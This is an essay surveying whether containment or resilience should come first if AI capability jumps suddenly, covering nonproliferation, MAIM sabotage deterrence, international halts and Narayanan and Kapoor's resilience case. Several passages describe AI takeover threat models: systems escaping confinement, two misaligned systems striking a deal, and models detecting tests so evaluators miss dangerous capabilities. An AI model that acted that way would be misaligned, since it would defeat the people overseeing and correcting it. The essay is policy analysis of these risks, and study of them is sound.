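# Containment or resilience if AI capability jumps suddenly

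## What containment, resilience and a sharp jump in capability mean

Containment and resilience are two strategies for managing the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Containment means keeping a dangerous AI system or capability within limits, for instance inside a sealed computer or in the hands of a few organisations. Resilience means making a society able to withstand harm and recover from it, wherever the harm starts. The two can work together, but they can also conflict, because giving many defenders access to powerful AI makes it harder to control who has it. The conflict becomes more serious if AI makes a sharp jump, an advance well beyond the earlier trend and too fast for defences and rules to adjust. Some writers call such a jump a discontinuity.

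The American AI company Anthropic had to make such a decision in the spring of 2026. Over a few weeks, its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human steering, and an attacker with the same model could have found them too.

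In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would keep the model off general release. It would give access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Withholding the model was a form of containment, and the repair work was resilience.

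### Four meanings of containment

"Containment" covers four different measures, and people who mix them up tend to argue past each other.

Confinement keeps a particular AI system inside technical boundaries. A developer might run a new model in a test environment with no internet access and watch what it does.

Nonproliferation limits how many people or organisations can obtain a capability. A government can control the export of advanced chips, and a developer can withhold a model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. Anthropic's decision in April was nonproliferation. The company still controlled its model but worried about who else would soon have something similar. Timing matters a great deal because anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments,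 explains that nobody can recall every copy once the weights are public. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but a determined person can keep a copy or find one elsewhere.

Pacing means deliberately slowing how fast AI capabilities improve. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed the initial training of the company's next model by at least six weeks to work on security and safety. Pacing is different from a halt, which Amodei calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The blogger Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and that this induces others to race.

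Incident containment stops an AI system that is already operating outside human control, for example by cutting off its computing power or network connections. It is meant to prevent or end a loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible.

An argument against one of these measures often doesn't apply to the others. Many organisations already know how to train capable models, which makes nonproliferation harder, but a laboratory may still be able to seal a test environment. If a model escapes that environment, confinement has failed, though export controls on chips may still be working.

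### Resilience and the other ways to govern a technology

Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability of a society and its systems to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt so that the next one does less damage. In their examples for AI-assisted cyberattacks, an organisation resists by requiring a second proof of identity at login and by searching its own software for weaknesses. It absorbs an attack by dividing its network into segments, so that it can isolate infected machines while backup equipment keeps critical operations going. It recovers by rebuilding its systems from offline copies without paying a ransom. Adaptation is slower and involves more people. Organisations report incidents to a qualified body, and governments reward those that improve their security.

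Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cybersecurity incidents are fairly mature, while software for detecting AI-generated content is at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against harm from AI, and the examples Bengio and colleagues list come from experience with other hazards. Spending on resilience is also small compared with investment in AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, offered seed grants totalling up to £4 million for projects that safeguard societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but for a group of causes that includes resilience.

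One system's resilience can depend on another's. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but delays on roads and railways kept airline employees from getting to work, and flights continued to run late. Similarly, a bank with excellent backups is still vulnerable if its electricity supplier has none.

The two strategies also differ in where their measures take effect. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* contrasts measures that modify or restrict an AI model with measures that change the society around it. Its example is a model that can write and send convincing fraudulent emails on a large scale. Even without control over the model, the police can enforce laws against the fraud, email providers can improve their spam filters, and insurers can repay the victims.

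Resilience is also part of an older scheme for governing new technologies in general. In the law review article *Resilience*, Marchant and Stevens (2017) sort approaches by whether they act before or after harm occurs, and by whether they let a technology go ahead or hold it back.

| | Lets the technology go ahead | Holds the technology back |
|---|---|---|
| **Before harm** | Risk analysis: estimate the danger from scientific evidence, then reduce it to an acceptable level. Example: a new chemical. | Precaution: restrict the technology until someone has shown that it is safe. Example: genetic modification of a flu virus. |
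| **After harm** | Resilience: limit the damage and recover. Example: artificial intelligence. | Liability: make whoever caused the harm pay for it. Example: a crash of a self-driving car. |

Risk analysis needs data that rarely exist for a new technology. Precaution tends to ignore the harm of going without the technology. Liability fails if the cause is hard to prove or the responsible company has gone bankrupt, and money is poor compensation for a fatal disease. Resilience is attractive because nobody has to predict the exact harm in advance. Marchant and Stevens recommend combining these approaches, with strong resilience reducing the need for precaution.

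They chose AI as their example for resilience because in 2017 they considered the risks of superintelligence "diffuse and distant". They also accept that the case for precaution is much stronger if the likely harm is serious and irreversible, which is why they put the flu virus under precaution. If a sharp jump in capability made AI more like the virus than they supposed, their own reasoning would support more precaution.

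Marchant and Stevens define resilience more narrowly than Bengio and colleagues do. They count only measures that take effect after something has gone wrong, though people prepare them beforehand. Bengio and colleagues also include measures that make a shock less likely. For example, suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences. Screening counts as resilience under the wider definition and as prevention under the narrower one. The wider definition is more useful for comparing resilience with containment, because under the narrower one much ordinary defensive work would belong to neither.

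Resilience also overlaps somewhat with containment. Marchant and Stevens list "kill switches" among their resilience tools, and Bengio and colleagues list automatic shutdowns that isolate infected systems. Both measures are close to incident containment. People who favour resilience therefore have no reason to oppose every form of containment, and they disagree with supporters of containment mostly about nonproliferation and pacing.

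### How fast counts as fast

Much of the writing on sudden advances is about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists his categories: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The length limits what anyone can do in response. Governments might negotiate and ratify a treaty during a slow takeoff, but during a fast one they could do little beyond carrying out existing plans.

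*Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives Bostrom's model of the process:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If people supply all the effort and both quantities stay constant, intelligence rises by the same amount every year. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system begins to do most of the work of improving itself, so the effort grows as the system becomes more capable. In the simplest case, the effort is proportional to intelligence, *I*, and recalcitrance, *R*, stays constant. The rate of improvement is then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*/*R*, where *c* is a constant, and intelligence doubles at intervals of (*R* ln 2)/*c*. If recalcitrance keeps falling, each doubling takes less time than the one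 before.

This feedback, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of it, is called recursive self-improvement. It can be very weak at first. The reading group's summary gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05% of its working time, which hardly speeds up the next improvement. The feedback becomes strong only when a project supplies most of what it needs for its own progress. Much of the disagreement over whether a sharp jump is likely is about how close AI is to that point.

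The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of takeoff speed that doesn't require measuring intelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. A slow takeoff would still be an economic upheaval, but several years of extraordinary growth would give warning. AI Impacts looked for earlier periods when the world economy failed an equivalent test and found two candidates, both before 3000 BC.

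A takeoff that lasts three years is moderate on Bostrom's scale but could be slow or fast on Christiano's, depending on how fast the economy grew beforehand. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes how steady technical progress could fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. If AI contributes little to the economy until just before it becomes transformative, output may double within a year without an earlier four-year doubling. AI can also become dangerous long before it measurably changes world output, for example if a model finds thousands of software flaws and puts banks and hospitals at risk.

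An advance also doesn't have to be discontinuous to be dangerous. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares progress in AI to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerous to ski. The comparison refers to a model by Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He expects significantly superhuman AI within a year after that, and the whole path could be smooth.

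For someone planning a defence, the speed of the advance matters relative to the speed of adaptation. Suppose a country needs three years to repair the software its essential services depend on. If a dangerous capability arrives overnight, none of the work is done. If it builds up smoothly over six months and repairs start on the first day, a sixth of the work is done by the end, and the country is still badly exposed. Gradual progress does give warning signs, but these help only if someone is measuring the right thing and is prepared to act.

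Company estimates suggest a gap of this kind. In April 2026 Anthropic said that defending the world's computer infrastructure might take years, while it expected AI capabilities to advance substantially within months. Amodei makes a similar complaint about political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, pointing out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Whether an advance is a sharp jump depends partly on who has to defend against it. An email provider that updates its filters daily may cope easily with an advance that overwhelms a hospital with ten-year-old equipment.

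### Three kinds of jump

It also matters who has the new capability, because this decides which measures are still available.

**A few developers hold a new capability.** Anthropic was in this position in April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic announced another case in December 2026. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They also decided to move their own systems to newer encryption standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They had time to combine containment with resilience because, as far as anyone knew, few people had the findings. Such a lead may not last long. Two companies made these discoveries independently, so a third might too, and the companies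 warn in their joint statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

**A known capability suddenly becomes cheap and widespread.** This can happen when a developer releases an open-weight model, a thief copies the weights of a closed one, or better methods cut the cost of training. Experts may have known about the capability for a year, but many more people can now use it. Nonproliferation has then failed for that capability, although it may still work for the next one, and most of the protection has to come from resilience. Safeguards inside the model help less because, as Bengio and colleagues note, users of an open-weight model can remove them through further training. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights, but they cite research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

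A capability can start with a few developers and then spread. Anthropic predicted in April that other actors would soon have cyber capabilities like those of its model. By October, Anthropic was offering advanced cyber capabilities to qualifying security professionals through a programme with three tiers of access.

**A system acts outside human control.** A jump could lead to this if the developers had designed their test environment for a weaker system. Confinement has then failed, and rules about who may own or use the system do little to stop it. Society is left with incident containment and whatever resilience it has already built. The capability need not be widespread, because a single copy in one laboratory could be enough.

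Different improvements in AI ability strain different defences. If AI becomes much better at discovering things, it weakens defences that rely on nobody knowing something, such as software with unrepaired flaws or DNA screening that recognises only sequences already known to be dangerous. Better planning strains checks that examine one step at a time. Mythos Preview combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to get from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine. Someone who assessed each flaw separately could have missed the danger.

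If AI becomes much better at acting on its own, this would weaken every defence that has to wait for a person, such as an emergency team or an official who must approve a shutdown. If it becomes better at adapting, this would most weaken defences that assume a system will keep behaving as it did before. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers can miss a dangerous capability before release. They may then choose boundaries that are too weak for the system.

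## The case for putting containment first

The argument for restricting AI first has four premises. A sharp jump leaves little or no warning, so defenders start work only once the capability exists. Some of the harm the capability makes possible is permanent. Resilience takes years to build. And only a few developers have the capability just after a jump, so that is when restricting it is easiest. The conclusion is that governments and developers should restrict the capability first and build defences in the time this gives them.

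Some people who defend versions of this argument worry most about misuse, in which people use AI to attack others. Others worry most about takeover, in which AI systems escape control and disempower humanity. The strength of the premises and the measures that would help differ between the two cases.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The general argument comes from Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is about technology as a whole. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a beneficial technology, a grey one is a mixed blessing, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom puts down largely to luck. Nuclear weapons, for example, need enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are very hard to make. If anyone could have built a bomb from glass, metal and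 a battery, civilisation might not have survived the discovery.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, and the world cannot reliably solve problems that need global cooperation. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

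The more people who have access to a catastrophic weapon, the more likely it is that someone will use it. Suppose each person or organisation with access has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, independently of the others. If a million people have access, the chance that at least one of them uses it that year is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. If 50 organisations have access, the chance is about 0.005%.

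The hypothesis is conditional, and Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. Some of the remedies he considers are also dangerous. Preventing every such crime could take surveillance of nearly everyone, and a world government strong enough to enforce the rules could become a tyranny. He doubts that humanity could or should stop technological development in general, but he thinks slowing particular dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones could help.

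### Who fears misuse and who fears takeover

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes three nonproliferation measures against terrorists and other misusers. Compute security tracks advanced chips and keeps them away from smugglers, information security protects model weights from theft, and model safeguards make an AI system refuse dangerous requests. The strategy relies on threats of sabotage against rival states, which can build their own models.

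The journalist Derek Thompson begins with misuse, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he accepts that the economic evidence so far fits the view of AI as a "normal" technology like electricity or the car, but asks what would follow if AI began to improve itself, which no earlier technology has done. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists who proposed the "normal" view, write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that Thompson also considers AI's risks emergent, meaning that they come from abilities even the developers did not expect. In their account, he argues that this justifies extraordinary regulation, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous, but does not specify exactly what the regulation would contain.

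The best-known writers who fear an AI takeover are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argues in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, everyone will most likely die. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also worries mainly about misaligned AI, which has goals its makers did not intend. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, has publicly joined them. In the lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

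A sharp jump strengthens the case of those who fear takeover more than that of those who fear misuse. Someone with a better model still needs more than the model to do harm. A would-be bioterrorist, for instance, has to obtain materials and equipment and learn laboratory skills, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders can intervene at each step. The defenders may also have the same model.

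In a takeover, the threat is the model itself, and a jump in capability could enable it to get around its safeguards. Giving defenders better AI may not help, because that AI could be misaligned too. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes a case in which the United States and China each rely on a misaligned system for protection against the other, and the two systems make a deal with each other. Defence might still work if some systems were aligned, but the AI Futures Project worries that none would be without a concerted effort.

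The kind of containment that makes sense depends on whether the threat is deliberate misuse or AI takeover. Reducing the number of organisations that have the capability from a million to 50 greatly reduces the chance that one of them wants to do harm. It reduces the risk of takeover much less, because a single well-meaning organisation could build the system that escapes. Restrictions imposed just after a jump may therefore come too late, so people who fear takeover want to restrict development before the jump, when there is less evidence that it is coming.

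### How much warning there would be

Supporters of containment have some evidence that AI can pass human ability quickly. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it may be a poor guide to politics or biology. But unexpected abilities also appear in general models. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Anthropic "stumbled upon" state-level hacking ability in Mythos.

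In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argues that superintelligence will come more slowly, through a thousand small steps, and reach some fields long before others. Scientific discoveries need validation and new products need factories, so many advantages would take years to have practical effects. This is a good objection to the idea that one country could suddenly dominate all others, but it applies less to cyberattacks, which need no factory. Mazarr himself expects a series of dangerous incidents that could begin within months.

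The AI Futures Project replies that gradual growth can still be too fast for people who wait for proof before acting. It compares AI with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a disaster. The other pointed out that very bad outcomes are rare and that the forecast depended on unproven assumptions. The second approach is often reliable, but here it would have delayed action until the virus was everywhere.

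Kapoor and Narayanan classify catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk because nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero, and they consider probability estimates for it too poorly grounded to guide policy. The AI Futures Project answers that estimates of nuclear war are also very uncertain. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters have disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. Governments still prepare for nuclear war. The project also argues that it can be worth preparing now for a crisis 25 or more years away, just as an earlier start on nuclear power would have made climate change easier to manage.

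These are strong reasons to prepare before a risk is immediate, but they don't show whether to restrict AI or strengthen defences. Someone who took the pandemic seriously in February 2020 could have closed borders or bought masks. Supporters of containment also need the other premises to justify restriction.

### Harm that nobody can undo

People can recover from an attack on a hospital's computers, but not from extinction. MIRI argues in *The Problem* that extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with current methods. According to MIRI, nothing stops AI at the human level, a system that far surpasses people is very likely to pursue goals, and developers don't know how to give it the right ones. A powerful system with the wrong goals would be lethal even if it weren't hostile. Soares says in IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within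 10 Years* that such a system could treat people as obstacles if they tried to limit its resources, change its goals or shut it down.

Engineers usually learn from failures. After a plane crash, they study the wreckage and change the design. If the first failure of a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from it, so the first attempt has to work.

Kapoor and Narayanan object that developers will get plenty of practice first. They argue that a system must do well at less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that one that badly misunderstands its instructions would fail at that earlier stage. The AI Futures Project replies that companies are often less careful than this. In 2025, an untested update led the chatbot on the social network X to call itself "MechaHitler", and the company put it back into service after a short interruption.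 A stronger reply is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in less important decisions is weak evidence of what they will do with more power.

None of this proves that the first failure would be final. A weaker system might attempt a takeover and fail, giving people time to respond, and Christiano's coin-flip estimate leaves a large chance that no takeover happens. Soares is more pessimistic and puts the odds at better than even that humanity has less than ten years left, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Both figures are personal judgements, but the premise doesn't need odds that high, because even a 10% chance of a permanent loss is large. According to Soares, many AI researchers now accept at least a 10% chance of extinction from a rush to superintelligence.

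### Slow defences and a short monopoly

The premise that resilience takes years is most convincing where attack is naturally easier than defence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about investing heavily in defensive technology while letting AI spread, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

Software is a better case for the defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years been far better than people at finding some flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders benefited most, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were testing. However, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that early internet worms completely upset the balance for a while, and that teenagers took down leading shopping sites and search engines. Society could withstand that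 period of adjustment, but it might not withstand a similar one with engineered biological viruses.

The remaining premise is that restriction is easiest while few developers have the capability. Anthropic, for example, could withhold Mythos Preview without any new law. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that nonproliferation is brittle and delays the spread of a capability by a few months at most, because competitors soon catch up.

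Their other objection is political. They consider a government measure extraordinary if it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not causing the harm, or bypasses the usual democratic procedures. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. Holding back one model for some weeks has few of them. Keeping a capability rare for years could require licences for new models, bans on open weights and perhaps limits on where researchers may travel. Kapoor and Narayanan want Thompson and others who favour extraordinary measures to say where they would stop.

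Supporters of containment can accept the estimate of a few months' delay and still want to restrict first. The delay is worthwhile if defenders use it to repair the most important systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think that evaluations before release could give defenders useful time. This argument works for software flaws, but less well for vaccines or hospital capacity, which may take years, and hardly at all for AI takeover.

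The AI Futures Project adds that concentration can make a quick response easier. A government trying to cut off a terrorist group's money after an attack will find it easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The same should hold for emergency limits on AI, as long as the government is willing to impose them on a few powerful companies.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Domestic restrictions don't bind other countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it didn't, so other states would have reason to disable the project either way. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state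 might first sabotage a rival's training runs covertly, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally strike data centres with conventional weapons.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that AI projects are easy targets. The projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as nuclear deterrence does, so it can work even if nobody finds out who did the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest one clear red line, which is a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human involvement. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can agree on a more stable arrangement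 with inspections.

The threat of sabotage works only if rivals detect the forbidden activity in time. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, because everyone would know that a nuclear attack had happened. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists several reasons why AI is harder to monitor. A country could automate its research in small steps, none of which clearly crosses the line. Better tools and methods could make its model more capable after training. Foreign spies would have to track abilities that even the developers cannot predict. Inspections would help, but a state would first have to force its rival to accept them by threatening to attack over something it cannot yet see.

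Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They also think a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but not how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

MAIM therefore depends on the jump being large enough for states to fear domination but slow enough for them to notice and act. The need for a slow jump conflicts with the premise that a jump leaves little warning. If automated research led to superintelligence in a few weeks, MAIM would probably fail when states had the most to fear. As a fallback, Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting earlier red lines and monitoring them through inspections, but those inspections would have to be in place before the jump.

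Sabotage may also only delay a project, because developers can restore a copy of the model from before the damage. Stuxnet, a worm that a state-level attacker used against nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In simulation exercises MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides kept advancing. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM might not stop a determined state. They still see value in it, because a state that has to protect its data centres has less to spend on research.

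The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could start the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. If leaders did believe it, each side would watch for ambiguous signs of progress with near-paranoia, and one misreading could lead to an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI projects may become well protected against cyberattacks and covert sabotage. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and using them on a data centre would risk nuclear escalation.

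Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that frightened states would consider sabotage anyway, and that it is better for them to agree on smaller first steps, talk about red lines and permit inspections. This is a fair answer in part, but a formal doctrine of sabotage could also make an attack easier to justify on poor evidence. Mazarr would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI development, while each builds up its resilience at home. He admits that attitudes could change if either side saw a single, profound threshold ahead, which is roughly what a sharp jump would be.

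### Halting development before the jump

MIRI itself proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors can find a data centre more easily than they can judge what a model will soon be able to do. But an earlier line would also delay some of AI's benefits.

Barnett and Scher develop this into a two-stage plan. Governments would first build what they call an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI development worldwide. They could then use it for a Halt, an international moratorium on the most advanced AI until researchers have good grounds to think they can continue safely. This might take decades. Soares would still allow narrower AI, such as systems for cancer research and safer self-driving cars.

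Barnett and Scher compare their plan with three other courses and rate the risks of each:

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off Switch and Halt** | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| **US National Project:** the US government races to control advanced AI | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light-Touch:** companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
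| **Threat of Sabotage:** a situation similar to MAIM | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, and their favoured plan unsurprisingly does best, but the row for the US National Project is still informative. Keeping AI in one government's hands would reduce misuse, but the race could make loss of control and war more likely. Someone who fears takeover would therefore want to avoid this course, even though it might appeal to someone who fears only misuse.

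Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a Halt would be difficult to implement and isn't a complete strategy. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. Barnett and Scher want the Off Switch in place first for much the same reason. The Off Switch would also have to exist before a sharp jump, and it requires treaties, inspectors and agreed ways to monitor chips in many countries. This form of containment may take years to build, as resilience does.

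## The case for putting resilience first

People who put resilience first would use the time before a jump mainly to build defences. A good defence can help against dangers nobody predicted and is still useful after a dangerous capability has spread.

### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky worked out the general argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), long before modern AI. The book contrasts two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting and preventing a danger before it does damage. Resilience means coping with a danger after it has appeared and learning from the experience. A government that bans a harmful drug is using anticipation. A medical industry that can develop drugs for new diseases makes a society more resilient.

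The better strategy depends on how well people can predict change and how much they know about what to do. As Short (1990) explains in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when both are high. If a town knows its river floods every spring and knows how to build a flood wall, it should build one. If it can't tell which of ten rivers will flood, it may do better to buy pumps it can use anywhere than to spend the money on a wall that could be on the wrong river.

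Wildavsky also thought that too much protection makes a system fragile, because a system whose parts never face small risks can't adapt to new dangers. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter about the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he opposed a ban on nuclear power, but he would have limited it if it were about to dominate the energy industry. He wanted the country to have several sources of energy so that it could cope if one failed.

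Resilience seems the better priority for a sharp jump in AI capability, because forecasters have by definition failed to predict it. Safeguards against one ability may be useless if the jump brings a different one. A government might prepare for AI-written propaganda, for instance, and then face a model that can break into its tax system. Offline backups, spare hospital beds and an experienced emergency team are useful in many kinds of crisis, including those unrelated to AI.

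However, a surprise also leaves less time to respond, and training a nurse takes longer than a week. The argument therefore supports building resilience before a jump rather than waiting to see what goes wrong. Short adds that backups help only if they don't fail together, and that joint failure is a serious risk in large, tightly connected systems. For example, a second data centre is little use as a backup if it runs the same faulty software as the first.

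### One chokepoint or many defences

The best-known argument for applying resilience to AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they think harm comes mostly from how people deploy AI. They also think many steps separate a new capability from its effects, so society has many places to intervene.

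They consider the model a poor place for the main defence, because harmful requests often look the same as harmless ones. A criminal who wants to trick a company's employees might ask a model to summarise some public profiles and then to write a persuasive email. A marketing department might ask for the same things. The model receives only the separate requests, which don't show how the criminal will combine the results.

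A different weakness of nonproliferation is that it relies on a single chokepoint. It protects people only while the capability stays with a few trusted organisations. One thief who copies a model's weights could defeat it, and so could one researcher who finds a much cheaper way to train models. In their 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare nonproliferation to a dam. If people rely on the dam and don't prepare for a flood, the damage will be greater when it breaks.

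The risk of a leak grows with the number of companies and years. Suppose five companies each have a dangerous model and a 5% chance per year of losing its weights, independently of the others. The chance that at least one company loses them within three years is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%.

Several defences in a row are less fragile than a single one. If an attacker has to get past four independent defences that each stop half of all attempts, one attempt in 16 succeeds. If one of the four fails completely, the success rate only doubles, to one in eight. But a sharp jump in AI capability could weaken all four at once. If each then stopped only a fifth of attempts, about 41% would succeed.

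Governments have had some success in keeping nuclear weapons rare, but it has taken inspections, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military force. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that this was possible only because enriched uranium is hard to get. They see no equivalent for AI, since the methods for building models are widely known. Hendrycks and Khoja, like MIRI, would answer that advanced chips are one. That is a good answer for the largest training runs, but chip controls would help much less if the jump came from a training method that needed fewer chips. They would also do little about a stolen model, which takes far less computing power to run than to train.

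Even successful nonproliferation would have drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to concentrate power in the few companies that could still build advanced models. Many businesses would then depend on the same models, and a flaw in one could affect every business that used it. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Safety research could suffer too, since only the companies' own researchers would have full access to the best models.

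Restrictions could also keep useful tools from defenders. Google's tools for testing open-source software find potential security problems more effectively now that they use language models. If developers made their models refuse such work, honest programmers would lose this help, while determined attackers could train their own models.

Kapoor and Narayanan see a precedent in encryption. The US government once controlled exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read private messages and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and later government decisions ended these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

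But encryption mostly protects the people who use it. A model that can design a virus may help an attacker far more than it helps a hospital. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on controls over materials and equipment, which would work against terrorists whether or not they used AI. In cybersecurity, they say restrictions would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changes. They accept that AI might upset this balance for a while, and a sharp jump in capability is one way that could happen.

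### Four groups of measures

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect experts to agree about the future of AI, so they look for policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong. They sort resilience measures into four groups and call the first three "no regret" policies.

| Group | Examples | If AI became superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| **A stronger society** | Protect the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
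| **Foundations for defence and policy** | Fund research on AI risks, require transparency from developers, hire technical experts in government, cooperate internationally | Still useful |
| **Defences for any future** | Build early warning systems, help defenders adopt AI, require reports of harmful incidents, protect whistleblowers | Still useful |
| **Wider access and shared authority** | Encourage competition and open releases, make AI widely available for defence, have several regulators instead of one | Could make AI harder to control |

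The fourth group contains the measures that conflict most with nonproliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures could make it harder to control a superintelligent AI. They still cautiously recommend them for now, but want policymakers to become better prepared to change course if AI develops differently.

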